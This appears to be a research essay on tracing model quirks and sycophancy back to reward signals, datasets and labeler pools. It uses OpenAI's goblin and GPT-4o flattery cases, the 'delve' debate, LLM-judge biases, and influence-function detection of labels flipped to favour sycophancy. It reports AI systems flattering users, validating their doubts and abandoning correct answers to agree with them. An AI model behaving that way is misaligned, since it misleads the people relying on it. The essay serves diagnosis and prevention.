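A model judging two answers may favor one because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so consistency doesn't prove good judgment.

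The same model can behave very differently on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only four points off in that test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 Haiku chose whichever summary came second.

Length bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the time. When the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the extra words may have improved the summaries, so the preference for longer ones may not be all bias.

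Judges can also favor text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four families rated the same answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, apparently largely because the text was more predictable to them. Zarei and colleagues found no such overall preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries.

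In a vendor's data, each of these biases could look like a human preference. Suppose 30% of a pool's choices come from a chatbot that picks the longer answer 74% of the time, and the people in the pool have no preference about length. The longer answer will win 0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 57% of comparisons. To an investigator, the pool would seem to prefer long answers slightly. If gushing verdicts tend to be longer than critical ones, the pool would also seem to prefer flattery.

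Position bias may look like carelessness if the task page shuffles the answers, because it adds choices unrelated to quality. If the page always shows the new model's answer second, a bias toward the second answer will look like a preference for the new model. Family preference could have a similar effect when labelers compare a lab's model with a competitor's and ask the lab's own chatbot to choose.

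Comparing the pool's choices with those of chatbots the labelers may have used can help tell these explanations apart, provided the chatbots see each pair in both orders. It also requires a record of the order in which each labeler saw the answers, which is worth adding to the eight provenance fields. Published bias figures are a poor substitute because they vary so much from task to task.

### Why agreement misleads

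Labs often have several people judge the same item and treat agreement as a sign of quality. Suppose three labelers work independently and each is right 75% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

If three annotators judge the same pair of answers independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all three paste the verdict of the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time, they always agree but the majority is right only 75% of the time, so the lab is paying for two extra opinions that add no information.

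Keeping only unanimous labels makes the problem worse. Three independent labelers all agree about 44% of the time, and when they do, they are right 96% of the time. The three who paste the chatbot's answers always agree, so the filter keeps every mistake the chatbot makes.

Now suppose two of the three labelers paste the chatbot's answers and Nora does her own work. If her errors are independent of the chatbot's, she will disagree with it on 37.5% of the pairs, and the other two will outvote her on all of those. A vendor that ranks labelers by agreement would put her last, although she is as accurate as they are.

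Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Researchers summarize this with an effective number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

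Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. The three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

### Declared and undeclared AI feedback

One can reasonably argue that chatbot labels are still no worse than human ones. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers at sorting tweets and news articles, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, published the same year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained models on AI preference labels for summaries and dialogue and got results comparable to training on human labels.

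More recent evidence is mixed. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checked whether replacing one human label per item with a model's would noticeably reduce agreement among the labelers. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% with the best prompt for each. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task. Passing doesn't show that models can replace all the human labelers, because the test replaces only one label per item. A model can also pass while misrepresenting the views of a minority.

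Developers also use AI feedback openly. Lambert describes it as a way to replace or add to human preference data, and in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Labels aren't bad just because a chatbot made them, although a lab that buys human judgments may want something AI feedback can't provide, such as a nurse's experience.

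Even if a chatbot's labels are as good as a person's, it matters whether anyone declared that a chatbot made them. Declared AI feedback can be traced to a known model and prompt, which may make it easier to trace than honest human work. If the flattery came from such a judge, an investigator can delete the sentence about warmth from its prompt, run it again on the same pairs, and see whether it still picks the gushing verdict. The same experiment with people would require hiring labelers and making sure that memory of the old guideline didn't influence them.

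When labelers don't disclose that they used a chatbot, an investigator doesn't know which labels to rerun, which model made them, or what the labeler typed. One labeler might have pasted both verdicts and asked which was better, while another might have added "be kind, he's a beginner". Detection can suggest that a chatbot was involved, but it can't recover the prompt.

Some projects let annotators use chatbots within limits. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues allowed annotators to consult chatbots but not to rely on them fully, and still called the result "human annotation". They kept these labels separate from those that AI made by itself, which helps with tracing. But we can't tell from this rule alone which of the human labels a chatbot influenced.

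A lab could build a chatbot into the task page and save the model version, the prompt and the reply each time a labeler used it. The lab should also keep the model available, because feedback openly made with a chatbot is harder to investigate once nobody can run that chatbot. Van der Weijden and colleagues had to use other models for their replication because OpenAI had stopped offering fine-tuning for the original ones. Labelers would probably use a built-in chatbot more than a forbidden one, though some would still use another in secret. The built-in chatbot would also have biases of its own.

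## Locating the dataset or reward signal behind a misbehavior

To find out whether chatbot-made labels or anything else in the feedback caused the flattery, an investigator has to start from the model and work backward. The first half of this search, as far as a dataset or reward signal, needs little help from vendors, because the lab already holds the models, the scores and the training data. It has six steps:

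1. **Measure the behavior.** Run a fixed set of prompts and count how often the model misbehaves. To measure flattery, present the same poems once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. The difference in praise is a better measure than the praise itself, since some poems are good.
2. **Find where it concentrates.** Split the answers by topic, language, product and settings.
3. **Compare model versions.** Run the same prompts on earlier releases and on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
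4. **Compare rewarded outputs with and without the behavior.** Take several answers that the model wrote to one prompt during reinforcement learning, and check which reward signals score the flattering ones higher.
5. **Search the training data** for examples of the behavior.
6. **Remove the suspect and retrain.** If the flattery disappears, the suspect was at least part of the cause.

The first five steps find only correlations. For example, flattering answers might score well because they are longer. A quick check is to remove the compliment from an answer and score it again. Retraining gives stronger evidence but takes far more compute, so a lab might repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, which may not develop the misbehavior in the same way.

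The number of examples a data search finds is a poor guide to their effect on the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) sampled 3,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open model, and looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model's weights. None of the directions it found concerned politics, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data, but three concerned the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1%.

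### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of such a search. It explains why the company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a mostly harmless habit.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Counting a word is easy, but the team might have missed this one if the researcher hadn't mentioned it.

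The numbers didn't look alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common, and this time OpenAI found where they concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

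(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI says the quirk arose partly because the model was following its prompt's instructions to be playful. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so the team suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

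OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16. If creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, creatures would score higher in 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the effect on the reward may have been small.

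The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the prompt still needed explaining. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. The model had apparently learned from the Nerdy reward to mention goblins in other settings too.

Reusing the model's own answers as training data can strengthen such a habit. When answers that mention goblins score well, the model writes more of them. Some of these answers then become demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

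An investigator who began with that search could have blamed the wrong source. The demonstrations often mentioned goblins and probably helped spread the habit, but the Nerdy reward had encouraged it earlier. If a vendor had supplied some of those demonstrations, it might have been blamed for a habit that came from OpenAI's own training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction for Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant animals (Willison, 2026).

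The public account doesn't report the result of the sixth step. It gives no goblin count for a model trained after the repairs, and a lower count wouldn't show how much each repair had helped, because OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the data. The account also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from. Reinforcement learning can only encourage what a model already writes at least occasionally, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The account traces the habit only to a reward signal, the first of the four levels.

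### The GPT-4o flattery

OpenAI's public account of a more serious problem a year earlier was less precise. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

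The explanation changed over the following days. In a Monday post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin blamed a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first full statement, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a combination of changes. All three explanations could be partly right.

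The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple example shows how this can happen without a fault in any one signal. If w is the weight given to the thumbs, then

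total reward = (1 − w) · r_primary + w · r_thumbs

Suppose the primary signal scores the gushing verdict on the poem 0.4 below the critical one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 above. At w = 0.3, the critical verdict is still ahead by 0.10. Suppose another change, perhaps to memory, then adds 0.15 to the gushing verdict's total. Without the thumbs signal, that change would leave the critical verdict ahead by 0.25, but with it, the gushing verdict is ahead by 0.05.

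OpenAI tests many training changes separately before combining them, and in this example each would pass. Removing either one would stop the model from preferring the gushing verdict, so an investigator who removed only one might blame it alone, whether it was the thumbs feedback or memory. Testing the changes separately and together would show that the model flatters only when both are present.

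OpenAI had also launched the update without any test that tracked sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. The Decoder, summarizing New York Times reporting, reports that a version called "HH" internally won the user tests because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic. A test that counts returning users will favor flattery if flattery brings people back.

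OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It didn't publish the weight of the thumbs signal or any comparison of scores with and without flattery. Restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, so it stopped the flattery without showing which changes were responsible. This account also traces the flattery only to the first level, a mixture of reward signals.

### Flattery in models with open records

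Outsiders can't repeat GPT-4o's training, but a few developers publish their models' checkpoints and most of the training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three of these models to find out when flattery appears during training. They tested whether each model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, agreed with users' opinions, and validated people who asked for personal advice.

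The table gives the results for opinions. A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50%.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of flattery, noting that models had at least 92% of their later score before it began.

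That figure understates how much preference training sometimes mattered, because the base models already scored above 70% on opinions. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, 7.2 of them from preference training itself. OLMo 3's largest increase came later, during reinforcement learning on automatic checks. An investigator therefore can't assume the same stage is at fault in every model.

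Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. They compared each model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and used the difference to score training examples. Demonstrations and preference data had fairly similar average scores, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of demonstrations, and datasets involving personas tended to score high.

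This evidence is limited because the researchers didn't retrain the models without the suspicious datasets, and a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused flattery. Amplifying the same internal activity more than doubled SmolLM3's sycophancy score on a set of test prompts but barely changed OLMo 3's. Preference training may also have contributed, since the answers it encouraged scored higher than those it discouraged.

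Labelers could also have influenced the demonstrations, because stronger models wrote many of them after going through preference training themselves. If labelers at one company taught a model to flatter, another company's model could pick up the habit by training on the first model's text. The second company might trace the problem to a demonstration dataset but have no way to see the labels behind it.

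### Why OpenAI's accounts end at a reward signal

Neither OpenAI account names a labeler pool, guideline or vendor. The innocent explanation is that the fault was in the reward signal itself, so there was nothing further to find.

This seems fairly likely for GPT-4o. The thumbs ratings came from users, not hired labelers, and the mistake may have been giving them too much weight. But OpenAI doesn't describe how it built the primary reward signal, and if that signal relied on preference labels, a change in the labelers could also have weakened it. OpenAI was moving work from Scale to newer vendors around that time. Nothing connects this move to the flattery. Someone inside the company could check for a connection by scoring the same answers with the primary reward from before and after the move.

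The goblin case is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't say who or what produced the Nerdy score. It could have come from a language model with written instructions to reward playfulness, in which case labelers may not have been involved and the instructions would be the next thing to examine. If it came from a reward model trained on people's choices, those people may have enjoyed the creatures, or they may have been following a guideline to prefer whimsical answers.

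OpenAI may also have looked further and found no more records, or identified the labelers and chosen not to mention them. Neither account reports a failed attempt to trace the behavior further, so there is no direct evidence for either possibility. A lab also has a practical reason to stop once it finds a reward signal it can remove, even if the guideline or labeler pool behind that signal could still shape the next one.

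### Did African labelers teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known attempt to trace a model's habit from outside began with the theory that ChatGPT got the word "delve" from its labelers. In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Many Nigerians objected that they had learned such words at school. On April 16, Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and suggested that workers training the models had passed on their own way of writing. Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory".

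The theory is right only if "delve" is especially common in the labelers' English. Those labelers must also have done work that could shape ChatGPT's style, their answers or choices must have favored the word, and training must have passed that preference on.

The evidence on whether ChatGPT got "delve" from its raters' variety of English is weak, but most of it suggests otherwise. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in medical abstracts. For example, "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any national variety in the International Corpus of English. But that collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in news writing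 before ChatGPT. One country's sample might therefore contain the phrase only once or twice, too few to reveal a difference even if Nigerians used it twice as often.

That news figure comes from a larger collection that Ugwuanyi (2026) examines in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern's claim, and argues that the dispute shows how readily people treat African English as suspect. The result counts against the claim but doesn't rule it out, because news is not business English and the collection includes years in which journalists could use ChatGPT.

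It is also unclear whether African labelers did work that could have taught a model to favor "delve". Sama's Kenyan labelers, the best-documented African group to work for OpenAI, labeled toxic text, and Kantrowitz describes their work as content moderation. Such labels would teach a model little about whether to write "delve" or "explore". Tech Policy Press describes interviews with workers in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa who train models like ChatGPT through micro-task companies, so other African labelers may have influenced its style. Outsiders don't know how many did, or what they were asked to judge.

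Juzek and Ward tested people's preferences directly in two experiments. In the first, 201 people in India compared pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one without. After exclusions, the remaining 607 ratings showed no clear preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people tended to prefer the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to work the words in, which may have made some abstracts worse.

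The second experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided some of these problems. The researchers first found words that Meta's Llama 3.2 used more after instruction and preference training than before it. They then had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and chose 30 pairs that were similar in length but differed sharply in how much they used those words. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and dropped 187, mostly for failing attention checks.

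In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Such a slight preference can still have a large effect. Under the formula that turns scores into probabilities, it corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If two answers start out equally likely, and reinforcement learning with the InstructGPT-style penalty continues until it reaches the best possible total, the odds of the preferred answer become

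e^(0.096/β) to 1

The ratio is about 2.6 to 1 with β = 0.1 and about 120 to 1 with β = 0.02. Real training usually stops before reaching these ratios, and a reward model may not learn such a small preference accurately, but the calculation shows how labelers could create a strong verbal habit without noticeably favoring a word.

The experiment still doesn't show that African English was responsible. Juzek and Ward had removed every version containing "delve", because people had become wary of the word. They also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, where people might have made the same choices. They leave open whether dialect, age or hurried reading explains the preference. Comparing Llama's two versions doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either, because the later version had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that much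 of the flattery in their own models appeared at that stage.

New experiments can't fully recreate the conditions of 2022, when few labelers had heard that certain words sounded like a chatbot. In the second experiment, people chose the wordier version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't, possibly because they had learned to distrust that word as well.

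Records from ChatGPT's early training would be better evidence. OpenAI would need the full text of the demonstrations and of the answers labelers compared, with the provenance fields for both. It would also need vendors to provide each labeler's pool, the type of work, and the variety of English the labeler had learned. An account's country alone might mislead, since people rent accounts across borders.

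With these records, OpenAI could take pairs of answers in which only one contained "delve" and compare how often different pools chose the answer with the word. Ideally, the pools would have judged the same pairs under the same guideline. If Nigerian labelers chose "delve" more often than British or American ones, that would support Hern's theory. If all the pools favored it equally, dialect would be a poor explanation. If none favored it, the investigator should check whether labelers had written the word into demonstrations or it had come from somewhere else.

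## Tracing from a dataset to a batch, guideline or labeler pool

Suppose an investigator has traced a model's flattery to one preference dataset. It holds 100,000 comparisons between a flattering answer and a more critical one, like the two verdicts on the poem, and labelers preferred the flattering answer in 53% of them. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score the flattering answer ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher, and reinforcement learning can turn even that small difference into a strong tendency to flatter. The investigator has to find out whether the preference came from everyone who worked on the dataset or from one batch, guideline or labeler pool.

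The investigator can compare how often different groups of labels favor flattery, retrain the model without one group, or use influence functions to estimate the effect of that retraining. Comparing rates takes far less computation than the other two methods, but it works only if the records include each label's group.

### Two pools that average 53%

Pool A supplied 20,000 of the labels and chose the flattering answer 65% of the time. Pool B supplied the other 80,000 and chose it 50% of the time. Together they give

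(20,000 × 0.65 + 80,000 × 0.50) / 100,000 = 0.53

Pool IDs let the investigator see the 15-point gap in minutes. Without them, the investigator sees only the 53%. A bad guideline that moved everyone from 50% to 53% would produce the same number but need a different fix.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when anonymous labelers have to pick one of two answers, their choices on a given pair reveal only the average preference. Better statistics couldn't show whether the labelers all wavered, were split into two firm camps, or would have called it a tie, because all three cases can produce the same data.

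Saravanan and colleagues show that two changes to the task recover the missing information. Letting labelers abstain reveals ties, and asking the same labeler the same question twice reveals lasting differences between labelers. If such differences exist, two labelers will disagree with each other more often than one labeler disagrees with herself.

Finding pool A by repeating questions would be expensive, though, while adding a column with the pool's name would cost almost nothing. If everyone in a pool is equally drawn to flattery on every pair, two randomly chosen labelers would disagree on 49.8% of pairs, and one labeler asked twice would contradict herself on 49.1%. Detecting such a small difference would take more than 40,000 repeated questions and would show only that labelers differ, not which vendor hired the labelers drawn to flattery.

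Even with that column, the gap may come from the topics each pool was given rather than from the labelers. Suppose both pools choose the flattering answer for 70% of poems and 45% of business plans. If poems make up 80% of pool A's work and 20% of pool B's, A's overall rate is 65% and B's is 50%, even though the two pools judge identically. The investigator should compare the pools within each topic or, better, on pairs that both pools judged.

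Reading individual labels is unlikely to expose pool A either. Its bias added 3,000 flattering choices, or 3% of the dataset, and preference data contains far more noise than that. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to check five open preference datasets. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of those disagreements must come from the reward model's mistakes or from pairs of nearly identical answers. But at that rate, a search for wrong-looking labels in the example would turn up 20,000 to 30,000 candidates, with pool A's 3,000 scattered among them.

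### Why 100,000 labels are worth far fewer

Suppose each labeler gave 1,000 labels, so that pool A has 20 people and pool B has 80. A person who likes praise will choose it repeatedly, so her thousandth label adds much less information than her first. Statisticians call this clustering, and they correct for it with the same formula that reduced nine chatbot judges to about two, applied here to each person's 1,000 labels. If the correlation ρ between any two labels from the same person is only 0.05, the investigator must divide the number of labels by 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. Pool A's 20,000 labels then carry about as much information as 390 independent ones, and pool B's 80,000 about as much as 1,570.

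The investigator can now compare the gap with its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance alone would cause:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 390 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,570) ≈ 0.027

The 15-point gap is about 5.5 times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation. A smaller gap would be another matter.

| Gap between the pools | Standard errors if every label counts as independent | Standard errors after allowing for clustering |
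|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 39 | 5.5 |
| 5 points | 13 | 1.8 |

An investigator who ignored clustering would be certain that a 5-point gap was real, even though two identical pools would differ by at least 1.8 standard errors about 7% of the time. At that threshold, someone who checked 30 faultless batches could expect about two to look suspicious.

Buying more labels from the same people barely helps, because with ρ = 0.05 one person's labels can't give more information than 20 independent labels. Adding labelers would help a great deal. With ten times as many, each giving 100 labels, the 5-point gap would be about five standard errors.

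All this depends on labeler IDs, because estimating ρ requires knowing which labels came from the same labeler. With IDs, the investigator can also run a check without a formula, by randomly splitting the 100 labelers into groups of 20 and 80 thousands of times and counting how often the groups differ by 15 points or more.

Labeler IDs are less useful if the lab has lost the list of who belonged to which pool. With ρ = 0.05, individual labelers' rates of choosing flattery would typically differ from their pool's average by about 11 percentage points. Around ten of pool A's labelers would choose flattery more than 65% of the time, but so would about seven of pool B's. A chart of all 100 labelers' rates would probably show one broad hump.

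Real annotators can be just as hard to sort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently each annotator answered related questions in one dataset of judgments about harm. Inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones. Although inconsistency is different from a taste for praise, a lab that removes everyone beyond some cutoff faces the same difficulty. In the example, a cutoff at 65% would remove seven people from the innocent pool and leave half of pool A in place.

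### When the pool and the guideline changed together

Suppose only pool A used version 4 of the guideline, which asked for "warm, encouraging" answers, while pool B stayed on version 3.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | No labels | 65% |
| Pool B | 50% | No labels |

The labeler pool and the guideline are confounded here too, so no analysis of the existing labels can show how much of the 15-point gap came from each. Some statistical software will still give an estimate, but only because it has dropped one of the two causes from the calculation. More labels of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely but would not separate the two causes.

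The investigator should first check whether pool A ever worked under version 3, even for a week. If so, comparing the same labelers before and after the switch can help fill the empty cell.

If not, someone has to collect new labels. In a crossed relabeling, the lab picks a few hundred of the original pairs, randomly assigns half of each pool's labelers to guideline version 3 and half to version 4, and has everyone judge the same pairs. The table gives the share of flattering choices under four possible outcomes.

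| Pool A, version 3 | Pool A, version 4 | Pool B, version 3 | Pool B, version 4 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 50% | 50% | The pool |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 65% | The guideline |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% | The two together |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Something else about the original work |

The third outcome could occur if pool A's team leads explained "warm" differently from pool B's. The fourth outcome is a good reason to repeat the two combinations that already have labels. If pool A no longer favors flattery under version 4, its earlier preference may have come from a tight deadline, labelers who have since left, or labelers using a chatbot, which they can't do while someone is watching.

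Such a test can be fairly small. Pool A has only 20 people, so ten would work under each version, along with ten from pool B. If each person judges 200 pairs, the lab gets 8,000 labels. After the correction for clustering, each of the four groups provides as much information as about 180 independent labels, and a 15-point effect of the pool or the guideline would be about four standard errors. The third outcome would be only about two standard errors, so a lab that suspects it should recruit more people. At the 95 seconds Nora spent on the poem, 8,000 labels take about 210 hours. Wages would be roughly $4,400 at the $21 an hour that Mercor paid on Musen.

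Labelers who spent months rewarding warmth may keep doing so after a manager gives them version 3, which is a bigger problem than the cost. The lab could use new recruits from the same vendor instead, but they might not share the old pool's tastes. It should also avoid telling anyone that the test is about flattery, since people who know will take more care than usual not to reward it.

### Retraining without one group

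Comparing rates shows what labelers chose but doesn't show how their choices affected the model. To test that effect, the lab can train one reward model on all 100,000 labels and another on pool B's 80,000, then have both score the same pairs. In the simplest case, the bonus for flattery would be 0.12 in the first model and zero in the second.

The experiment also needs a control, a reward model trained without 20,000 randomly chosen labels. That model should keep its bonus of about 0.12. If its bonus falls too, the cause is the smaller dataset or chance. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the lab should train each model several times. Pool A's labels were also the only ones made under version 4, so removing them can't separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the guidelines. The lab would still need the crossed relabeling to do that.

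A large lab can retrain a reward model without one pool, but testing every label that way is impractical. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measuring each label's exact effect requires one model for every label plus one trained on everything, or 100,001 models in the example. Even limited checks take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a search for the sentences that teach language models grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to confirm its results by retraining, or nearly eight months on one GPU.

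### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight, without retraining. For a label z, the usual formula is

influence(z) = −∇L_test(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on the label. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter.
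- L_test is the loss on a small test set for which the investigator knows the right answers, such as pairs in which the critical verdict should win.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and one label can't move them far.

The formula multiplies the direction in which a label pushes the model by how freely the model can move that way, then measures how the movement affects loss on the test set. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would increase that loss.

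For example, a reward model might have a single parameter w, the bonus it gives for flattery. Training it on all 100,000 labels gives w = 0.12. H is 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.25. The gradient is −0.47 for a label where the labeler chose flattery and +0.53 for one where the labeler didn't. Removing a label changes w by roughly its gradient divided by 100,000 × H, so removing one where the labeler chose flattery lowers the bonus by about 0.00002.

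Adding up the effects of removing all of pool A's labels gives

(13,000 × −0.47 + 7,000 × 0.53) / (100,000 × 0.25) ≈ −0.096

Retraining without pool A would lower the bonus by 0.12. The estimate is 20% too small because the formula assumes a tiny change, but removing pool A removes a fifth of the data. Such errors matter in a trace because the suspected source is usually a whole group of data.

In the example, a flattering choice has the same influence whichever pool it came from. Pool A made 13,000 of the 53,000 flattering choices, or about 25%, compared with 20% of all labels. Even a perfect list of the labels that taught the model to flatter would therefore contain much the same mix of pools as a random sample of all labels. Influence scores can identify a pool only if the investigator can add them up by pool, which requires the same IDs as comparing the pools' rates.

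### Finding sycophantic labels with influence scores

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test of the method in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. They then trained reward models on the altered data and tried to find the flipped labels.

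Min and colleagues could not have done the calculation exactly. They trained only a small add-on to an eight-billion-parameter model, but the add-on still had 42 million parameters, so H would have contained nearly two quadrillion numbers. They used an approximation called DataInf and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For a dataset of 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

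Min and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods, such as measuring how unusual each label looked, reached about 0.6. They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence method's detection rate for sycophantic labels was 14.8% higher than GPT-4o's and 11.9% higher than Gemini's. Both models are now old, and a current one might well do better.

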